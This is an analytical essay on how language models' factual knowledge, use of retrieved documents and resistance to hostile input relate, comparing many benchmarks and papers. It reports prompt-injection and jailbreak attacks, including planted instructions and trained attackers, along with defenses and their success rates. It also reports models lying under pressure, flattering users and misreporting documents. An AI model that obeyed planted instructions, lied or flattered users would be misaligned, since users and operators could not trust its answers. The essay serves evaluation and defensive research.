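On the conflict view, training can change each ability, but improving one tends to damage another. Suppose a retrieved leaflet puts the threshold for refunds at 15 minutes and the model remembers 30. A model that habitually follows documents will be wrong if the leaflet is a forgery, and one that habitually relies on its memory will be wrong if the company changed the rule last month. If documents are right in 90 of 100 such disagreements and memory is right in the other 10, always following documents gives 90 correct answers and always relying on memory gives 10. To get both kinds of case right, the model needs some way to tell which source is correct.

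Much of the training data for grounding rewards only the habit of following the document. Half of the 10,000 training examples in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) have passages that contradict facts. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) supplies 99,094 examples with the names in the passages swapped, so the rewarded answer is false. This training is meant to stop models from substituting their memory for the document, but it also makes them more likely to follow a forged one. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes the opposite danger, that a model fine-tuned largely on questions it can already answer learns to ignore documents.

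Holders of this view can also cite *When Context Misleads* (2026), which found that larger models learned better from examples in the prompt but were less resistant to misleading ones. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal state to make its answers more truthful and found that it also refused fewer harmful requests. They traced this to components involved in both behaviors, which may explain the conflict.

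Even successful training against injections can interfere with ordinary tasks. *RAISED* (2026) points out that a model may leave a task unfinished if the next step depends on guidance in a tool's output. For example, the rail company's booking tool might reply that the assistant must check seat availability before taking payment. An assistant that has learned to disregard every instruction from a tool would leave the booking unfinished.

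### Factual losses in search models

Training for one task may also erode an ability that the model already had. Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, looked for such losses in search models. Many modern retrievers began as language models and were then trained to convert text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, so that a question and the passages relevant to it receive similar lists. Wu and colleagues compared nine retrievers and three rerankers, which re-sort a retriever's best results, with the language models they were built from.

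Each test item has an opening passage and four continuations, one true and three that each contain a small factual error, such as "Wireless Bill" in place of "Telegraph Bill". A language model's choice was the continuation to which it gave the highest probability, and a retriever's was the one whose embedding was closest to that of the opening. The retrievers scored 12 to 43 percentage points below the language models they were made from, with a median loss of 28. The language models typically got 60–70% right and the retrievers 25–35%, where guessing would get 25%.

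The team then gave the strongest retriever 1,000 candidates instead of four, and its accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.6%. The language model behind it had scored 67.4%. Wu and colleagues interpret the fall as sensitivity to the number of distractors, but its small size seems more notable. The 996 extra candidates came from other questions, and the retriever kept about 80% of its correct choices after they were added. It was evidently good at finding the right subject but poor at distinguishing a true sentence from a near copy. A rewording test also suggests this. After GPT-4.1 rephrased the true continuations to resemble the openings less, the two search models tested got right only about 30% of the items they had previously answered correctly.

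Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because estimating probability and measuring similarity are different tasks. A retriever's weights could still encode a fact that its similarity scores don't reflect. Probing both models' internal states would be a fairer test of what the retraining erased.

The result also concerns retrievers, not the models that write answers, so it doesn't show that grounding training makes a chatbot forget facts. For the rail company, it means the retriever may rank a forged refund rule as high as the real one. The model that writes the answer would then have to detect the forgery.

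### Experiments that train one ability and measure another

If a team trains the same model with and without one set of examples, it removes the differences between models that can distort a correlation. Any change in a second ability must then come from the examples or from chance. Such experiments are therefore better evidence about cause than correlations are, although each result applies only to the models and training method the team used.

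Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow the user's request over instructions planted in the data. The success rate of one set of attacks fell from 95.7% to 0.5%. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and from 50% to 48% on GPQA Diamond. Results were broadly similar for four other models. *LocalAlign* (2026), which uses a related method, reports a small gain on the harder exam MMLU-Pro, from 42.25% to 44.12%.

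The results depend heavily on the details of the training. When Chen and colleagues always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's. It completed only 15.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of tool use, compared with 84.5% when the position varied. Its GPQA score also dropped to 38.9%.

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) retested the improved 70B model and found a problem that the original tests had missed. Without worked examples in the prompt, it scored 84.5% on MMLU, the same as the untrained model. With five worked examples, the untrained model scored 82.8% and the trained one 28.4%. The trained model can't have lost the facts, since it still gave them when asked directly. Shilov and colleagues suspect that training on single requests gave it habits that fail in other formats.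 On MMLU-Pro with five examples, Chen and colleagues report 67.6% for the trained model, but Shilov and colleagues report 16.1%. Their figures for the untrained model also differ (67.7% and 56.3%), so the two teams probably set up the test differently.

Shilov and colleagues' own defense is stronger evidence that the abilities can be separated. They left the weights of Llama 3.3 70B unchanged and trained only 46,080 added numbers, which control how much attention each part of the model pays to trusted and untrusted text. The strongest of their trained attackers succeeded 99% of the time against the undefended model, 82% against Meta-SecAlign and 1% against the new defense. The defended model scored 82.4% on MMLU with five examples, almost the same as before. The defended and undefended models have the same stored knowledge and nearly opposite resistance to attack, which counts against both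 a strong version of the supporting view and the claim that resistance has to reduce knowledge. But because exams such as MMLU are multiple-choice, they could miss a loss of unaided recall.

The evidence on grounding is more favorable to the conflict view. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with models' beliefs. They asked models to summarize both and measured how much less often the summary was faithful when the claim contradicted the model's beliefs. For Tulu 3 70B, whose developers published its intermediate versions, this gap was 4.2 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 31.2 after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On safety-related topics, the final model often reported the opposite of the document's claim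 without any warning.

To test the cause, Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the preference examples for a smaller model so that faithful summaries of disputed documents counted as the better answers. Rerunning preference training with these examples cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. In a separate experiment, removing the safety examples from training reduced the gap by only 1.6 points. The model became more faithful on safety-related topics but slightly less so on ordinary factual ones, where its own knowledge seems to have interfered.

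However, a faithful summary of a false document is sometimes the right response. If a passenger asks what an old leaflet promised, the assistant should report it accurately, but it should not rely on the leaflet to tell her whether she is owed a refund. It can serve both purposes by reporting the leaflet's claim and separately noting that the rule has changed, which Zahraei and colleagues count as faithful. The conflict therefore seems to come largely from training that rewards only one of these behaviors.

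Some researchers have tried to train models both to use valid evidence and to resist misleading evidence. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trains a model to fall back on memory when passages are unreliable. On questions the model could answer from memory, the method improved performance by an average of 22.89% over ordinary RAG training when passages were wrong or mixed, and performance with correct passages remained stable. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) rewards a model for keeping a correct answer against invalid evidence and for changing its answer when the evidence is valid. On school mathematics problems, this cut the success rate of attacks in retrieved documents from 65.5% to 6.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model.

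Resistance learned in one setting may not carry over to another. After Mishra and colleagues trained models only against hostile follow-up messages, those messages succeeded 18% of the time, but the same text succeeded 53% of the time when presented as a retrieved document. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem in abstention training. If answerable and unanswerable questions came from different datasets, models could learn to recognize the dataset instead of checking whether the document contained the answer.

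### Five questions that separate the views

These experiments show what developers can change through training, but the rail company has to choose among models that other companies have already trained. The three views predict different answers to five questions about such models.

| Question | If knowledge supports the other abilities | If the abilities are separate | If the abilities conflict |
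|---|---|---|---|
| Do the scores rise together across models? | Yes, even among models of similar general capability | Only because newer models improve at most things; little connection remains at equal capability | At equal capability, models that gain on one score tend to lose on another |
| Do models that know more use retrieved documents better? | Yes, even when every model gets the same passages | Not consistently; training in reading and grounding matters more | No, particularly when a passage correctly contradicts what the model remembers |
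| Does knowing the answer protect against a false document? | Yes, each model resists more on facts it knows | Only if training taught the model to check documents against its memory | It may, but models that resist false documents also reject more true corrections |
| Does knowing the answer protect against a user's false claims? | Yes, each model corrects more errors about facts it knows | Not reliably; a model may know the fact and still agree if training rewarded agreement | Models that defer to users accept false claims, and models that stand firm reject true ones |
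| Do factual models resist injected instructions and harmful requests? | Yes, because they recognize more dangers | Not because of their knowledge; the developer's safety training decides | No, because they follow planted instructions more capably and know more that an attacker can use |

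## Whether the scores rise together across models

The first of the five questions can be checked with published scores if the same models were tested separately on each ability under the same conditions. FACTS, the set of factuality tests that Google announced in December 2025, comes closest to this for factual accuracy and use of retrieved documents, but it doesn't test resistance to adversarial prompts.

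### The FACTS tests

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports four tests of 15 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. One test uses images, and the other three cover memory, web search and supplied documents.

The Parametric test has 2,104 closed-book questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of the television series *The Rockford Files*. The questions cover topics that many users had asked about, and Wikipedia contains every answer, so most models have probably seen the facts in training. To keep the test hard, the team used only questions that five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) all got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each response three times.

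The Search test has 1,884 questions that usually take several lookups. For example, to find which film by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first, the model has to identify him, find his films and compare their release dates. Every model uses the same search engine. The team dropped any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, which removed many of the questions where memory would have helped most.

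The Grounding test gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each judge the response, which fails if it contains a single unsupported claim or is too vague to be useful. On 320 responses that people had also rated, the judges agreed with the human ratings 76% and 72% of the time. About four in five of these responses were grounded, so approving every response would have matched the human ratings more often, but would have caught no unsupported claims. Random mistakes should mostly average out over the test, but a judge that is too lenient towards one style of writing could inflate the scores of a whole family of models.

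| Model | Parametric | Search | Grounding | Declined on Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% | 54.7% | 7.9% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5% | 64.6% | 45.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 62.4% | 50.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2% | 65.0% | 54.8% | 29.9% |
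| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 60.0% | 69.9% | 5.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 14.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29.0% | 74.5% | 61.8% | 31.3% |
| o4-mini | 20.5% | 66.2% | 29.3% | 10.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.4% | 66.3% | 56.1% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% | 67.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 67.3% | 43.1% | 14.4% |

We can calculate the correlations between the tests from these scores, though Cheng and colleagues don't report them. The correlation between Parametric and Search is 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only 15 models, the 95% interval is wide, from −0.02 to 0.80. The correlation is 0.33 between Parametric and Grounding (−0.22 to 0.72) and 0.18 between Search and Grounding (−0.37 to 0.63). All three are positive, as the supporting view predicts, but none is statistically distinguishable from zero.

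The correlation between Parametric and Search also depends heavily on a few models. Without Gemini 3 Pro, which came first on both tests, it falls to 0.27. Correlating the models' ranks instead of their scores, which limits the influence of any single model, gives 0.23. The correlation between scores rises to 0.64 without the two Gemini 2.5 models. There is some reason to leave these out, since the team built parts of the Search test from questions that Gemini models had failed, but choosing which models to drop after seeing the results makes it easy to get a preferred answer. The paper also gives two Search scores for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 74.5% and 69.8%, and using the lower one raises the correlation to 0.54.

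Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost identical Parametric scores, but Claude scored 13 points higher on Search and Gemini nearly 8 points higher on Grounding. OpenAI's o3 slightly outscored GPT-5 on Parametric but scored only 36.2% on Grounding, against GPT-5's 69.6%. If the rail company had chosen between o3 and GPT-5 by Parametric score, it could have ended up with an assistant about half as likely to give a useful answer that the company's documents fully supported.

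Nor do the scores move together consistently when a company releases a new model:

| New release | Parametric | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | +13.2 | +19.9 | −5.2 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude 4.5 Opus | −2.6 | +8.2 | +7.3 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | −12.6 | −15.3 | −19.6 |

Google's new model improved at recall and search but kept less closely to the documents it was given. Anthropic's improved at search and use of documents, while its recall stayed level or fell slightly. OpenAI's got worse on every measure, and was the only one of the three whose scores all moved in the same direction.

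### How much of a low score is caution

A model can get a low Parametric score because it lacks the facts or because it declines to answer. The paper's figures for accuracy on attempted questions help separate these two causes. Each figure is the overall accuracy a model would have had if it had answered every question and been right at the same rate. This probably overstates how well the model would have done, because models tend to decline the questions they are least sure of.

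Claude 4.5 Opus was right on 35.5% of the questions it attempted. Declining questions therefore lowered its score by perhaps five points, and it would still have been far behind o3 if it had answered every question. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference is under two points. GPT-5 mini, by contrast, declined two-thirds of the questions and got 49.6% of the rest right. Its score of 16.0% could considerably understate how many questions it could have answered correctly, or it may have attempted mainly the easy ones.

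When we measure knowledge by accuracy on attempted questions, its correlation with Search rises from 0.50 to 0.54 and its correlation with Grounding from 0.33 to 0.45. Models' caution about answering may therefore hide part of the relationship between knowledge and the use of documents. But this measure is also biased, because it overstates the knowledge of models that attempt only easy questions.

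Models' tendency to decline is more consistent across tests than their accuracy. The models that declined most often on Parametric also tended to decline most often on Search, with a correlation of 0.67 (0.24 to 0.88). Removing GPT-5 mini, the most extreme case, raises the correlation to 0.71. This suggests that declining is partly a general tendency of a model, as expected if developers instill it in post-training.

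Declining to answer also lowers a model's Search score. Three Claude models with Parametric scores of about 30% were right on 88–90% of the Search questions they attempted, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro at 87.6%. Their Search scores were lower than Gemini's because they declined 17–27% of the questions, while Gemini declined 4%. An assistant that has little stored knowledge but is usually right after it looks things up might be adequate for a passenger asking about a refund.

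### Knowledge and guessing in AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures knowledge and guessing separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the company's benchmark, which had 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were easy or ambiguous. The model is prompted to answer only if it is confident, and is told that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

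A grading model marks each response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Partially correct answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate, along with wrong answers and abstentions. The main score is the one that Wei and colleagues suggested, with a penalty of one point for a wrong answer. If *A* is accuracy and *H* is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, then wrong answers make up *H*(1−*A*) of all responses and the net score is

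$$100\,[A-H(1-A)]$$

A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth among the 36 models in the paper, because only three had more right answers than wrong ones. No model did this, and all but one attempted at least 65% of the questions despite the instruction.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
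| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49 | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31 | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (newer questions) | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 67 |

The first four models are from 2025. GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 guessed more and gave ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, gave less than half as many correct answers as either but still had a better net score than GPT-5.

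Jackson and colleagues also compared the net score with their company's index of general ability, which at the time did not include this benchmark. Models' rankings on the two often differed. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with modest general scores, had a higher net score than the much more capable Kimi K2 Thinking. The current index is less suitable for this comparison because AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so the two are bound to correlate to some extent.

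Larger size seems to improve a model's knowledge much more than its restraint. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that larger models tended to be more accurate on its benchmark but were not always more reliable. The best model also depended on the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. The rail company might reasonably give the law and business results more weight than the overall ranking.

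Accuracy has risen greatly since then, but the hallucination rate has not changed consistently. Gemini 3 Pro took first place when it was released in November 2025, but its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Claude Opus 5's net score was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

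Artificial Analysis (2026) describes a similar trade between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer model got 1.8 more questions right per hundred, but its hallucination rate rose by 9 points. That increase amounts to only about two more wrong answers per hundred questions, and the net score did not change. The rate rose so much partly because there were fewer questions left that the model could get wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave as many wrong answers as Fable 5, despite a much lower hallucination rate. A company that cares how many wrong answers its customers see should therefore calculate that number instead of relying on the hallucination rate.

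In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and omits those that had become too easy. It also uses a different grading model, so the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. These scores imply that it gives a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

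Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Because the questions have changed, it's impossible to say exactly how much Google's models have improved, but the new questions alone could hardly explain a fall from 88% to 4%. Google seems to have changed, in about a year, how its models respond to questions they can't answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the next lowest rate, at 8%. On the old question set, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B. These results show that a model with very little factual knowledge can still rarely give a wrong answer, provided it abstains instead.

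### Which safety tests track general ability

Neither FACTS nor AA-Omniscience covers hostile input. The broadest comparison across models that does is an older paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). It examines which safety benchmarks measure something distinct from general ability and which ones any stronger model would do better on. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress in safety.

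They began by giving each of 26 chat models a capability score. They collected the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including school mathematics, common sense, medical exam questions and the academic exam MMLU, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. If *z*<sub>ij</sub> is model *i*'s rescaled result on benchmark *j*, the capability score is

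$$C_i = w_1z_{i1}+w_2z_{i2}+\dots+w_{12}z_{i12}$$

where the weights *w* come from the analysis. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in all 12 benchmarks. It ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a strong open-weight model at the time, to −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability test. They treat correlations below 0.40 as low.

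| Benchmark | What a model must do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| ANLI | Judge whether one statement follows from another, on examples chosen to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | Do language tasks with typos, rewordings and distracting sentences | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same with stronger alterations | 0.46 |
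| Sycophancy test | Avoid repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuse harmful requests | −0.31 |
| TAP | Refuse jailbreaks that another model writes and refines | −0.43 |
| GCG | Refuse requests followed by an optimized string of characters | −0.28 |

The tests at the top have correct answers that a more capable model is more likely to find. This is true even of ANLI and AdvGLUE, which researchers designed to be adversarial. The alterations in AdvGLUE seem to have made little difference to what it measures, since GLUE, the unaltered test, had a correlation of 0.62. A company could therefore expect a generally better model to cope better with passengers' typos, but not to be better at disagreeing with a passenger who is wrong, because the stronger models in this group were considerably more likely to agree with a user's preferred answer.

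The jailbreak results are weaker evidence than they look. With 26 models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.39 away from zero to be statistically significant, and only the correlation for TAP passes that threshold, by a small margin. The team also used jailbreaks developed on other models instead of adapting them to the models under test. Some weak models may have appeared safe because they couldn't follow a complicated jailbreak or write anything harmful enough to count. The figures do rule out a strong tendency for the more capable models of early 2024 to refuse jailbreaks more reliably. Developers have trained later models much more intensively against such attacks, so the relationship could well be different now.

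Ren and colleagues found the same kind of split between two measures of calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score combines the squared calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, and the second term dominates across models. The net score in AA-Omniscience similarly mixes two things, and Fable 5.2 leads on it mainly because of its extensive knowledge.

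MASK, a newer test of honesty, uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes and then puts it under pressure to say something else. An informal analysis compared the MASK results of 24 to 28 models with their results on three capability benchmarks. The share of responses that were not lies correlated at 0.52 with scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles (95% interval 0.23 to 0.70), at 0.47 with LiveBench, a mixed set of tests (0.15 to 0.71), and at only 0.15 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions (−0.21 to 0.50).

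The exam that requires the most specialist knowledge had the weakest correlation with honesty, though the intervals overlap too much to draw a firm conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied unusually often for its ability, and excluding it raised all three correlations, to 0.58, 0.59 and 0.32. The honesty measure is lenient, because a model that dodges the question counts as not having lied.

### Models of equal ability

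General ability can raise two scores together even if neither affects the other, and partial correlation is the standard way to adjust for this. It estimates how closely two measures, *x* and *y*, are related among models with the same value of a third, *z*:

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose closed-book accuracy and resistance to false documents have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with general ability. The partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.02. Nearly all of the apparent relationship would then be due to general ability. The result changes a great deal with the starting figure:

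| Correlation between knowledge and resistance | At equal ability | View it would favor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.61 | Knowledge supports resistance |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | The abilities are separate |
| 0.3 | −0.37 | The abilities conflict |

In these invented cases, all three original correlations are positive. A positive correlation like the 0.50 in FACTS therefore fits each of the three views until somebody adjusts it for general ability. Even then, 15 models would be too few to tell the views apart, because the 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.02 would run from about −0.5 to 0.5.

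The adjustment can also remove too much. Ren and colleagues' capability score includes MMLU and medical exam questions, both of which test recalled facts, so holding it constant removes some of the differences in knowledge whose effect we want to measure. If knowledge did help models resist false documents, the partial correlation would understate the benefit. A capability score built only from mathematics and puzzles would avoid some of this problem, although a lab that trains its models hard on mathematics may also train them hard on everything else.

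Models from the same company may also have similar scores, because companies differ in their training data and in the behavior they reward. In the FACTS data, differences between the four companies' averages account for about 1% of the variation in Search scores, 27% in Parametric scores and 50% in Grounding scores. With so few models, chance alone would produce about 21%, and only the Grounding figure is well above that.

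Subtracting each company's average from its models' scores removes these differences. The correlation between Parametric and Search then rises from 0.50 to 0.61 (0.06 to 0.88), while the correlation between Parametric and Grounding falls from 0.33 to 0.24. Within a company, models with higher Parametric scores therefore tend to score higher on Search. This is most likely because they are also the company's larger or newer models, but these figures can't separate that from an effect of knowledge.

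Grounding scores seem to depend much more on which company made the model. Google's three models scored between 30.7% and 76.4% on Parametric, but between 69% and 75% on Grounding. One of the two judges was a Gemini model, which may have helped them. But the other judge was GPT-5, and OpenAI's models ranged from 29.3% to 69.6% on Grounding, so sharing a maker with a judge did not guarantee a good score.

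## Whether models that know more use retrieved documents better

In the Chinese SafetyQA experiment, searching before every answer helped small models most and narrowed the gaps between models. A model that knows more could still stay ahead if it reads documents better or can answer from memory when a search fails. Even when nobody has planted false documents, how much either advantage matters depends on how often the retriever succeeds.

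### Why retrieval narrows the gap

Let *s* be the chance that the retriever finds the right passage, *u* the chance that the model reads that passage correctly, and *k* the model's closed-book accuracy. If the model falls back on memory whenever the search fails, then

$$\text{accuracy}=s\,u+(1-s)\,k$$

Suppose that the search succeeds 90% of the time and the model reads 95% of the right passages correctly. A model with a closed-book accuracy of 70% then answers 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 92.5%, of the questions correctly. A model with a closed-book accuracy of 30% gets 88.5%, so a gap of 40 points has become a gap of 4. With a worse retriever, knowledge matters more:

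| Searches that find the right passage | Model that knows 70% | Model that knows 30% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.5% | 88.5% | 4 points |
| 50% | 82.5% | 62.5% | 20 points |
| 20% | 75.0% | 43.0% | 32 points |
| None | 70.0% | 30.0% | 40 points |

A model needs its memory only when the search fails; otherwise, its accuracy depends on how well it reads the retrieved passage. If the better-informed model read only 90% of the right passages correctly, its accuracy in the first row would drop to 88.0%, slightly below the other model's. With a good retriever, a five-point difference in reading can therefore outweigh a 40-point difference in knowledge.

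The rail company's refund rules are an extreme case. Hardly any model will have memorized them, so *k* is close to zero for every model, and paying for a better-informed one would do little to make up for a bad retriever.

Two charts from OpenAI show a similar narrowing for its GPT-5-generation models. On one of the tests, FActScore, which checks the individual facts in long answers, seven models had error rates from 3.7% to 37.7% without browsing. With browsing, OpenAI reports rates from 1.0% to 5.7%, but only for five of the seven, and the omission of the other two may account for some of the narrowing.

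The formula is too simple in several ways. It uses a model's average closed-book accuracy for the questions on which the search fails, but these are often about obscure facts that the model is less likely to know, so its memory would help less than the formula implies. The formula also doesn't distinguish between wrong answers and abstentions, and it treats *s* and *u* as independent of the model's knowledge.

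Perhaps the most important omission is that a failed search can do harm. The retriever usually returns something, and the model may take a wrong answer from an irrelevant passage instead of using what it remembers. Suppose that the search succeeds half the time, that the model answers 95% of questions correctly when it does, and that irrelevant passages make the model lose half of the answers it would have remembered. A model that knows 70% of the answers then scores 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%, which is worse than without retrieval. A model that knows 30% has fewer correct answers to lose and still improves, to 55%.

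### How consistently models use what they find

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, measured how often retrieval does this kind of harm under ordinary conditions. They gave 11 models 1,891 questions and claims from five datasets, including real Google and Bing queries, scientific claims to verify, and customer support questions about the website builder Wix. Two retrievers, one matching words and the other meaning, supplied between 5 and 100 passages in three orders. The team added no misleading text, so any bad passages came from the retrievers' ordinary results.

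They defined three measures. A model might answer a question correctly from memory and with 5 documents, incorrectly with 10, and correctly again with 25.

- The no-degradation rate is the share of attempts with documents that are at least as good as the attempt without them. Here it is two out of three.
- Retrieval size robustness is the share of larger document sets that do at least as well as every smaller set. The set of 10 fails this test and the set of 25 passes, so the result is one out of two.
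- Retrieval order robustness is one minus twice the standard deviation of the scores when the same documents appear in different orders. If the model is right in all three orders, or wrong in all three, the result is 1. If one order gives a different result from the other two, it is about 0.06.

All 11 models scored above 75% on all three measures, a better result than in earlier studies that used artificial distracting documents. This suggests that ordinary retrieval errors do only limited damage.

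However, the no-degradation rate can make models with more knowledge look worse than they are. When answers are scored as either right or wrong, retrieval can only degrade answers the model would have got right from memory. If retrieval makes a fifth of these wrong, a model that gets 70% of answers right from memory has a no-degradation rate of 86%, one that gets 30% right has a rate of 94%, and one that gets none right has a rate of 100%. Cao and colleagues recognize that a model can appear robust by being consistently wrong, so they also report the geometric mean of the three measures multiplied by average accuracy.

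Results were much worse for the Wix questions, which need long answers. Retrieval size robustness was only about 47% on a sample of 50. But small changes in wording can raise or lower the score of a long answer, and any drop counts as a failure. If extra documents had no effect and scores fluctuated at random, without ties, the measure would average 29% over the six set sizes. A score of 47% is therefore better than chance, and it doesn't mean that adding documents harmed half of the answers. The rail company should still expect more variation in a long explanation of a passenger's rights than in a one-line answer about a platform.

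To test whether a model's own knowledge makes it more robust, the team first asked each model to answer from memory, then showed it that draft along with the documents. This modestly improved robustness for most models. GPT-5 became more robust while its average accuracy hardly changed, so two systems with the same accuracy can differ in how consistently they use documents. The draft also made models rely less on the documents. For every model except the Claude models, the best score across the different set sizes was lower with the draft, and the average accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B fell sharply.

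Reasoning also seems to affect robustness. The Qwen and GPT models became noticeably less robust when reasoning was switched off or reduced to a minimum, even on questions that a single passage could answer. The models presumably knew the same facts either way, so something other than stored knowledge must account for the difference.

Cao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of perfect robustness. As they added documents, they kept the best answer each model had given up to that point. This raised GPT-5's accuracy by 8 percentage points and the small Qwen3-4B's by 15, which brought the small model close to GPT-5. They take this as a sign of how much robustness matters. The estimate probably overstates the benefit, because the method uses the correct answers to choose among up to 18 attempts, and a weak model has more wrong answers that a lucky attempt could replace.

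### Reading documents about invented companies

Researchers can compare models on reading alone by asking about things no model could have memorized. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about fictional companies, products and people. Each question comes with at least eight passages in random order, some relevant and some only similar in subject. In the formula, *k* is then close to zero and *s* is one, so differences between models mostly reflect *u*.

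The benchmark has 54 answerable questions in four overlapping categories. Integration means combining facts from several passages, and reasoning means drawing a conclusion that no passage states or doing a calculation. Logic means handling differences in wording, such as recognizing that a ban on electronic devices applies to wireless earphones. The table category covers reading tables in various formats. Another 60 questions test abstention, and most of them are answerable questions with the relevant passages removed. The team tested 15 models in Japanese and English, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

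Eight of these models also have scores on the closed-book FACTS test, so we can compare the two results. The figures below are for the English version.

| Model | Closed-book (FACTS) | Integration | Reasoning | Logic | Table | Abstention | Declined answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 83% | 70% | 83% | 77% | 88% | 9% |
| o3 | 57% | 83% | 87% | 90% | 81% | 83% | 7% |
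| GPT-5 | 56% | 83% | 74% | 90% | 84% | 93% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 100% | 74% | 80% | 81% | 93% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 92% | 83% | 83% | 90% | 88% | 6% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 83% | 78% | 90% | 84% | 90% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20% | 92% | 57% | 60% | 52% | 97% | 37% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 75% | 70% | 87% | 81% | 92% | 7% |
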